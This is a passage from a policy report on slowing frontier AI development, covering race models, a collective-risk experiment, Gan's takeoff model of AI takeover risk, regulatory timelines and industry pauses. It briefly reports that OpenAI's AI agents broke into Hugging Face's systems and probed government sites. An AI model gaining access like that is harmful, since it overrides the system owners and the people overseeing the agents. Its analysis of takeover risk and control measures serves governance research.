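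Roussel and colleagues believe that C, as governments perceive it, is rising, citing opinion polls, statements by leading researchers and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Tan, covering much the same period, observes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. Worrying about AI has become more respectable, but that is weak evidence that any government values a pause more than a lead.

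The pause in this model is easier to accept than a real one, because it makes development perfectly safe and one state still wins the prize when both pause. A moratorium that postponed superintelligence indefinitely would require both states to give up much more.

### An experiment with an unknown deadline

None of these models tests how people respond when they don't know how much time is left. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a laboratory game about avoiding a shared loss.

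In one experiment, 246 people, mostly students in Brussels, played a game in 41 groups of six. Each player began with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each round. The target was 120 units, so a fair share was 20 each. If the group reached the target before the game ended, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost that money.

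Some groups knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, while others knew only that it would last ten rounds on average. In the low-uncertainty groups, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from round 8 onwards. In the high-uncertainty groups, the chance was one in five from round 6 onwards.

| | Groups that reached the target | Players in successful groups who gave exactly 20 |
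|---|---|---|
| Known deadline | 8 of 12 | 44% |
| Low uncertainty | 9 of 14 | 31% |
| High uncertainty | 7 of 15 | 19% |

People contributed earlier when the deadline was uncertain. Successful groups with a known deadline reached the target only in the last round, while those with an uncertain deadline reached it by round 8 on average. But acting earlier did not bring more success, and the success rate was lowest under high uncertainty. The differences in success rate were not statistically significant (p = 0.50), but 41 groups are too few to rule out a real effect in either direction.

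Uncertainty also made contributions less equal, as more players gave either more or less than their fair share. In groups that succeeded with an uncertain deadline, players tended to give more after the others had given more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no significant link of this kind in successful groups with a known deadline.

Related simulations suggest why an uncertain deadline might prompt early action. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players usually put off their contributions as long as they could. Waiting would be a poor plan under either form of uncertainty in the Brussels experiment, because the game was more likely than not to end before round 10. In the same simulations, uncertainty about the size of the target reduced success. AI developers face this uncertainty too, since nobody knows how much safety work is enough.

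The experiment applies only partly to AI races. It supports the idea that people who share a danger may act sooner when they don't know how long they have. But nobody in the game could win a prize by contributing less and finishing first. Giving early also cost no more than giving late, and six players who each gave the maximum could reach the target in five rounds, before any game could end. A developer that slows down, by contrast, gives up income and may lose its place in the race.

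The players also knew the average length of the game and the exact chance that it would end after each round, so they didn't have to guess whether it was likely to be short or very long.

Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, found a pattern closer to the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their simulated players contributed nothing at low risk and moved towards contributing enough at high risk. Cooperation was hardest at intermediate risk, where being able to contribute over several rounds made success more likely. Developers would lose this advantage in a race that moved too fast for them to observe and respond to one another.

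### When self-restraint can replace a rule

Voluntary restraint is most likely to work when the hazard is so high that each firm would slow down even if its rival did not. Firms also have to know the hazard is that high and start slowing down before AI capabilities have moved far ahead of safety work.

At intermediate hazards, some governance is still useful, but it may not have to be law. Each firm needs a reason to expect the other to hold back and a way to notice quickly if the other stops doing so. A joint announcement backed by embedded evaluators might provide both. Once both firms were pacing themselves, neither would want to stop, because the other would start racing again.

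The threat of retaliation weakens if the race ends once someone wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms go on earning profits indefinitely, so a firm that stops holding back still faces its rival's response. In an early race for one overwhelming prize, that response may come after the prize has been won. Retaliation fails in the basic model for the same reason. Self-enforcing pacing is therefore more plausible if transformative AI arrives through a long series of improvements than if a single breakthrough decides the race.

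At low hazards, firms race because racing is better for them, but it may not be better for anyone else. In the invented example with a 5% hazard, the two firms' combined gain from racing is worth about 0.7 years of one firm's current profit. At the same discount rate, a disaster that cost outsiders more than about eight years of that profit would outweigh the gain. Benefits to outsiders from faster progress would raise that figure, but a catastrophe could easily cost society far more than that.

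Finally, developers have to act on their own estimates of the hazard. In the example, a firm that believes it is 5% will race even if its rival believes it is 15% and offers to pace. The most optimistic developer can therefore set the speed for everyone. If each developer independently had a 20% chance of thinking the hazard too low to justify pacing, the chance that at least one would think so is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. A common rule would also bind the most optimistic developer.

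## How much can a common rule achieve in a short takeoff?

Under a common rule, a developer that slows down need not fear that its rivals will press ahead. How much the rule improves safety depends on how long it can delay development and on what developers do during the delay. Two working papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantify both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three laboratories racing against each other with the same three laboratories under a common rule. The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines whether a regulator can limit both the danger and the delay.

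In Gan's main scenario, racing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule that could delay development for more than four years would reduce this to about 6%. If only one year of delay is available, the chance ranges from 2% to 68%, depending on what the rule requires laboratories to do during that year.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes most of the scenario from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the forecasting group published in August 2026. The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that three companies racing at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75%, or about 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped that risk. These figures are judgments,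 and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of keeping AI under control.

The model also needs a figure for how much danger a month of safety research removes, which no one has measured. Gan infers one by assuming that a 12-month pause, with ordinary safety research continuing, would produce the fall from 75% to 40%. On this assumption, each month of that research removes 8.3% of all later danger. But the AI Futures Project's 40% described a whole system of risk assessment, so this central number depends on one group's guess and on Gan's interpretation of it.

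Both papers date from November 2026, and neither appears to have been peer reviewed. Gan used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to derive the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and reports checking all of its output.

### How the takeoff model works

At full speed, each laboratory uses half of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the rules are.

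The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so four times the compute makes it twice as fast. Better models also make the research more productive, and by the end of the takeoff the same compute achieves ten times as much. Together, these effects make research 28 times as fast by the end of the 18-month takeoff. A laboratory therefore needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three to cover the second.

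Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which protects against every later model. The hazard at any moment is:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger per month of running a model of a given capability, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, both in a laboratory that knows nothing about safety. A year of ordinary safety research raises S by about 1.03, which cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been.

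A laboratory that slows down therefore spends more months running each dangerous model, but it knows more about safety by the time it builds the next one. If safety research is productive enough, the second effect is larger.

The monthly hazards sum to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.39. Gan assumes that three-quarters of H comes from the second half of the capability range, which a racing laboratory crosses in the last three months. The model includes no danger after the takeoff period ends, on the assumption that a highly capable AI still under control could help keep its successors safe.

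### Racing against a common rule

The common rule in the first paper sets the same research share for all three laboratories, at the level that maximises their combined expected profit. Safety research stays at 5% of compute in every case below.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
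| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan supposed that racing laboratories would spend half of their compute on capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must depend on arriving early for them to choose this. The resulting contest is fairly mild. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. A race can therefore be very dangerous without being winner-takes-all. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival dates, racing would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%.

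The second row describes something close to a halt. Development still finishes in 69 months because compute keeps doubling, and by then it would have grown almost 2,900-fold. Even 0.06% of that compute would be more than a laboratory's entire supply at the start. Few industries could sustain that growth for six years, particularly while a rule held back their main product, so the 69 months shouldn't be taken too literally.

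The limit on delay matters more. With 12 months of delay instead of 51, the same kind of rule reduces risk only about 40% as much.

The profits that this rule maximises, like the payoffs in the basic model, leave out what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe or gain from having the technology earlier.

### Why the laboratories go so much faster

Gan explains the gap by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because the delay only makes profits arrive a month later. A racing laboratory needs a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

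Part of the difference arises because a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the prospects of all three, but each counts only its own loss. This adds 0.005 to the reduction each laboratory demands. Competition for the prize adds 0.075, because a laboratory that slows down alone is less likely to win. A common rule delays all three equally, so their chances of winning don't change.

The contest may be a smaller part of the problem than these figures suggest, because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed no longer helped a laboratory win it, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If laboratories still competed but each counted all the danger it created, the risk would fall to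 33%. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, an average of 65%.

### Partial restraint, safety quotas and open research

If only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one laboratory also achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

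This may be too pessimistic about voluntary pacing, because the laboratories in Gan's model choose one research share for the entire takeoff period. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't watch a rival and respond. Gan accepts that the results could differ if leads were observable and strategies could change.

A rule could instead require more safety research without limiting speed. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The risk would fall further, to about 46% in an illustrative calculation, if laboratories kept capability research at 50% of compute. But because they feel safer, they raise it to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. Combining the same safety quota with a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

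The size of this rebound is doubtful because the model leaves customer income out of the laboratories' payoffs, and a real company would hesitate to give up all its sales to do more research. Its direction is more plausible, and also explains why the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race in this model.

Open research could in principle replace the rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would bring the same danger closer for all of them. Gan shows that they would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, publication takes time, companies withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published, so the idea is more useful as an explanation of the race than as a policy.

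### If the takeoff takes nine months or thirty-six

The table holds the contest for the prize fixed and varies how long the takeoff period would last if laboratories spent half their compute on capability research.

| Takeoff period at a 50% research share | When laboratories race | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months, 77% risk | 63 months, 10% risk |
| 12 months | 9 months, 79% risk | 65 months, 8% risk |
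| 18 months | 18 months, 75% risk | 69 months, 6% risk |
| 24 months | 26 months, 70% risk | 74 months, 5% risk |
| 36 months | 39 months, 66% risk | 84 months, 4% risk |

The common rule removes 67 percentage points of risk in the shortest takeoff and 62 in the longest, so a shorter takeoff does not weaken the case for the rule. But a shorter takeoff doesn't reduce the delay the rule needs either. In the shortest takeoff, the rule adds 56 months to a race that would have lasted seven, and a regulator would have to put it in place before or during those seven months.

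Gan's original calibration fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no contest, however strong, would lead laboratories to choose the assumed 50% research share. A short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each extra month spent running a dangerous model adds more danger. At a 50% share, a month of delay removes about 0.11 of total hazard through better safety knowledge, whether the takeoff lasts nine months or 18. The extra exposure adds back 0.026 in an 18-month takeoff and 0.064 in a nine-month one.

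Delay is then worth so much less that a laboratory would do better to leave 50% and either slow almost to a halt or race as fast as possible. If the contest keeps its original strength, laboratories race as fast as possible, spending 95% of their compute on research. The failure therefore concerns the assumed speed of the race and is not evidence that short races can do without a rule.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. In the AI Futures Project's published forecasts, which Gan cites, the median length of this period ranges from nine to 18 months. But each forecast also gives a one-in-ten chance that the period lasts much longer, more than 3.6 years in the lowest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the highest.

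### Options for slowing a laboratory down

Regulators can't simply choose a takeoff period, so they need a rule that laboratories can follow and auditors can check. The AI Futures Project proposes four options.

| Option | What laboratories must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all compute to serve customers | Companies can generate training data in advance, and staff can still make models more efficient |
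| Compute floors | Spend at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish | It gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models for research | Use only models that are at least nine months old to do AI research | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
| Risk cap | Stay below a set risk, such as 1% a month, as outside assessors judge it | Companies may put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could misuse their judgments |

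The second option requires publication because an outsider can hardly tell safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety quota to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments for fear of revealing them.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of the four options if done well, but also the hardest to carry out. It would start with a simple option and work up to the risk cap.

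The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates coding. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good today, but all support trying out a moderate version immediately.

If a rule takes effect at a capability level, nobody needs to predict the date, but someone has to recognise when AI reaches that level. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

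### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

The risk cap is a hazard ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe each month. A government may also want to limit the delay, for fear that a foreign rival will catch up. Gan examines whether a government can promise both in a second paper.

In the scenario, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Gan chose this level because a company that slowed down just enough to comply would finish exactly 12 months late, if safety research were as productive as assumed.

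Whether both promises can hold depends on how quickly safety knowledge can grow:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If a laboratory spent all its compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.
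4. The takeoff period may last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of delay.

The 17.2 months of safety research fit within the 30 available. If the research were only half as productive as assumed, it would take about 34 months, and a regulator couldn't keep both promises under any rule. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity. A regulator that can't rule out a lower figure has to give up one promise or find a safer way to build the final model.

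Passing this test does not guarantee success, because a laboratory that spends everything on safety research never develops the final model at all.

### Learning first and developing afterwards

Gan proposes a policy that comes close to the limit. For the first 12 months, laboratories stop improving their models and spend all their compute on safety research. They then follow their original development path, exactly a year late.

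Growing compute makes this possible. During the year of learning, a laboratory's compute quadruples, so research that would have taken half of the original compute now takes one-eighth of the total. The other seven-eighths can stay on safety research while development runs at its original speed.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether another policy could succeed. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8% at 69% of the assumed productivity and 2% at 100%.

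Customers would get nothing for the full 30 months. Gan calculates that they would lose only 13% of the value of five years' service, because most of it comes in the later years, when AI models are better and compute is more plentiful. But the companies would have no sales during those 30 months, and the model doesn't cover how they would pay for their data centres.

A milder version shortens the learning phase to 7.5 months. Laboratories would then spend 21% of their compute on capability research, 40% on safety and 39% on customers. Customers would lose about half the value of the first two years' service but only 4.1% over five years. The policy leaves an 8% risk if safety research is as productive as assumed, but the risk would exceed the ceiling if it were any less productive.

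### Different ways to use one year of delay

The table compares the rules at the assumed productivity. Each rule delays development by up to 12 months. The figures for a 75% risk at full speed come from Gan's results, and the last column is an illustrative calculation that scales the total hazard down proportionally.

| Rule | Risk if full speed carries 75% | Risk if full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
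| Older models for research, with a 21-month lag | 68% | 21% |
| Hazard ceiling, slowing only when it binds | 65% | 19% |
| Pause from month 10, all compute to customers | 63% | 19% |
| 7.7% of compute on capability research, 5% on safety | 47% | 12% |
| Pause from month 1.5, research compute moved to safety | 20% | 5% |
| 7.7% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 16% | 4% |
| Learn for a year, then 5% of compute on safety | 9% | 2% |
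| Learn for a year, then all spare compute on safety | 2% | Below 1% |

Rules that move a lot of compute into safety research early do much better than rules that only slow development. The two rules that put 7.7% of compute into capability research follow the same timetable, but the one that also moves another 20% of compute from serving customers to safety research leaves about a third as much risk as the other.

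The hazard ceiling does badly because it starts to constrain the laboratories only after about 13 months, when the models are already dangerous. Risk also accumulates over many months just below the ceiling. Thirty months at the maximum permitted hazard would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe, even if the laboratories never broke the rule.

The AI Futures Project would probably dispute this ranking, because it argues that time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, safety research is equally productive throughout and early knowledge keeps its full value. Under those assumptions, an extra month at the start removes 0.117 of total hazard, while a month added after month 15.9 makes things worse unless the laboratory moves more compute into safety research.

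Gan relaxes both assumptions by letting productivity triple during the takeoff and making half of the early knowledge obsolete. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start to about month nine, but waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. Rising productivity helps the hazard ceiling much more. If productivity triples and early knowledge keeps its value, the ceiling removes 65 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the compute floors do.

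Learning first is more fragile because laboratories might learn too little about systems that surpass human experts from a year of work on models that can only automate coding. If half of the early knowledge became obsolete, keeping both promises this way would require safety research to be about 7% more productive than Gan assumes.

### If safety research is weaker than assumed

A rule that fixes how laboratories use their compute also fixes the timetable, so if safety research turns out to be weak, the risk is higher. Under a hazard ceiling, weak safety research leads to a longer delay instead, because laboratories must wait until they know enough to proceed.

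The ceiling would delay development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. If the risk at full speed is still 75%, the ceiling would also raise the risk, to 82% at half productivity and 95% at a quarter, because laboratories would spend so long running dangerous models. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, fixed compute floors would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points with no additional delay.

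The comparison depends on whether weaker safety research also makes racing at full speed more dangerous. If so, halving the assumed productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 94%. The ceiling then lowers that risk to 88%, but this requires almost 33 months of delay.

Gan tested the rules under ten assumptions about safety research and later danger, adjusting each rule to use a year of delay. Compute floors reduced the risk in all ten cases, by 15 to 71 percentage points, and an early pause devoted to safety did about as well. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. Floors and early pauses therefore look more dependable for a regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is.

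Compute floors reduce risk only if safety research makes progress. If it made none, the floors would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because laboratories would spend longer at each level of danger and learn nothing from the extra time. The early pause would lower the risk by about five points even then, because compute would keep growing during the pause and laboratories would afterward pass through the more dangerous levels faster.

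### What changes if the risk is 25%

Many people think 75% is far too high. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan therefore repeats the main calculations with a 25% risk at full speed.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule with no limit on delay | 5.8% | 3.8% |
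| Research share under that rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Share of the gap the contest explains, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |
| Productivity needed for both promises, under any policy | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity at which learning first keeps both promises | 69% | 69% |

The common rule still removes most of the danger, although the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Laboratories that race still go much faster than they would if they chose their speed together. The rules in the previous table also stay in essentially the same order, because a lower hazard reduces the danger under each of them.

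At a 25% risk, the hazard that laboratories impose on one another explains more of the gap, on average, than the contest for the prize does. The contest matters less at lower risks. Below about 12%, laboratories would use more than half of their compute for capability research even if speed did not help them win.

The productivity requirements stay the same partly because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102. If the danger turned out to be lower, a government might prefer to keep the original ceiling. By the same arithmetic, safety research would then need to be only about 35% as productive as Gan assumes for both promises to be possible, and about 46% as productive for learning first to keep them.

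## Can rules be made and enforced in the time available?

A common rule can make a takeoff much safer, but only if governments or developers put it in place before AI reaches the most dangerous stage. Many people doubt that governments can move fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

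The comparison fits most AI laws so far. If the dangerous stage is two years away, a comprehensive law that the US Congress passed in 2027 would probably take full effect too late. But some measures take only weeks, and legislators can create emergency powers in advance. The measures already in force do little to limit the speed of AI development, which is a larger problem.

### How much time there may be

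Forecasts of very capable AI differ by more than 20 years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, individual members | AI that fully automates coding | 2027 to 2030 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI, which must pass harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
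| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The figures from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, date from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published its results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting events. Both of the institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

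*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much forecasts depend on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differences in wording could move answers about the same milestone by another 10 to 15 years. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

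Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their study for the research organisation RAND, also note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. They call this "an argument for urgency" and compare it with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

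A speed limit would be needed from the start of the takeoff period, before transformative AI arrives, so none of these forecasts gives the deadline for setting one. There is less time to set the limit than there is until transformative AI. If AI automated coding in 2028 and takeoff lasted a year, a speed limit that began in 2029 would miss most of the takeoff.

### A measure that has reached its ceiling

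Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive rely on judgment, but researchers can test the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes successfully half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at about four months.

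The measure no longer works well for the strongest systems. In May 2026, METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This test can't show whether the four-month doubling has continued, slowed down or sped up since then.

Newer evidence is less direct. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said after the November 2026 elections that a growing body of evidence, including a new METR report, suggests companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. The takeoff period would then start at the early end of the AI Futures Project's range.

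### How long laws have taken

Legislators need time to negotiate a law, and companies and officials then need time to prepare for it. The table shows only the preparation time. Its starting dates for the American laws come from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the rules for frontier AI.

| Law | Became law | What begins, and when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Fines for developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 24 months |
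| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | September 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports, January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Safety and reporting duties, January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois' SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly independent audits, 2028 | About 18 months |

The European case was the slowest. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until more than five years later. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system that the proposal had barely addressed. Even dates fixed in law can be postponed. In July 2026 the EU moved the start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

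California's law took effect much sooner, probably because it mainly requires companies to publish plans and report accidents. Independent audits require auditors and standards for them to apply. The American laws suggest that a state can introduce simple duties within months, while duties that involve checking a company's work take longer.

The Illinois law's first audits come 18 months after its signing, which is a long time in AI. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will double four or five times in that period. A developer whose system could complete a 16-hour task in July 2026 would have one that could complete a task of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by January 2028. If progress fell back to one doubling every seven months, the figure would be about 95 hours. Either way, auditors will examine systems considerably more capable than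 those for which legislators wrote the rules.

None of these four laws limits how fast a company may improve its AI. They could still support a later speed limit, because a regulator needs to know what a company is building before it can tell the company to slow down.

### Why Congress is slower

A federal law would cover most of the leading laboratories at once, but Congress divides responsibility for AI among many committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes one attempt to pass such a law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. Those assigned to the science committee cleared it in July, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House.

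The safety rules for the most powerful models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. In September Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing in November, and he called the process "frustratingly slow".

A special committee on AI might speed up legislation. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own powers. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also said that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He has a point, since a hasty law might regulate the wrong systems.

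### An accord that works in months

The White House accord shows how much faster a voluntary measure can be. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised internal controls to track what their AI can do, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

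In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force told laboratories to report incidents and began work on a 120-day clock, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. On 3 December it met representatives of the six companies and agreed dates for putting the accord into practice. The White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these deadlines:

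- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors three months after signing the accord, whereas Illinois gave its audits 18 months. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". It is also unclear how long an auditor hired by the end of December would need to see enough to reach a judgment.

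The accord also does not limit speed. Such a limit would be hard to reconcile with the task Trump gave the Force, which is to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead the world in superintelligence.

Advocates of binding rules consider this kind of transparency incomplete. Shortly before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory audits and safety standards set by the government. Their objection is strongest when a company finds something alarming just as a rival is about to overtake it. An auditor might confirm the danger, but the accord gives nobody the authority to stop the work.

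### Companies that slow themselves down

A company can pause its own work within days. OpenAI did so twice after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it stopped training its latest models until it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

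Anthropic has tried to slow down before an accident forces it to. Amodei followed his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with a November sequel that gave some specific steps, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It says it will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continue.

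Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has checked that internal use is safe. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days and let a regulator lengthen the wait.

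One advantage of a waiting period is that it slows developers proportionally more as AI research speeds up. Suppose a company needs six months to build each new generation and can do nothing towards the next one during the wait. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle from six months to nine. If AI assistance cut the building time to one month, the cycle would be four months instead of one. However fast the research became, the company could complete only about four generations a year under a 90-day wait, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

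In practice, the effect would be smaller. The company could keep working with its older models during the wait, or make each new generation a bigger improvement. The proposed law would cover models with large gains in capability, so a company might also divide one large gain into several small ones. In Gan's comparison, a related rule that allowed only older models in AI research reduced the danger relatively little, even with a much longer lag.

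The larger weakness of company pauses is that they bind only the company that makes them. Gan's model suggests that one careful laboratory among three achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A company also decides for itself when its pause ends.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic's example helps at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages rivals to race as well. He also considers its standards far too low. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei largely agrees about the need for laws, since most of the essay's proposals are for legislation, but he rejects a complete halt as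 "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Three bills that could stop a dangerous model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had in early December 2026 for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

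| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main power | Set safety standards and block models that fail them | License each advanced model before release | Require audits and incident reports, with no binding federal safety standards |
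| Effect on speed | Can limit how fast capabilities grow | Can delay a release | Can suspend development in an emergency |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, require companies to set and obey limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the resources they put into development. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

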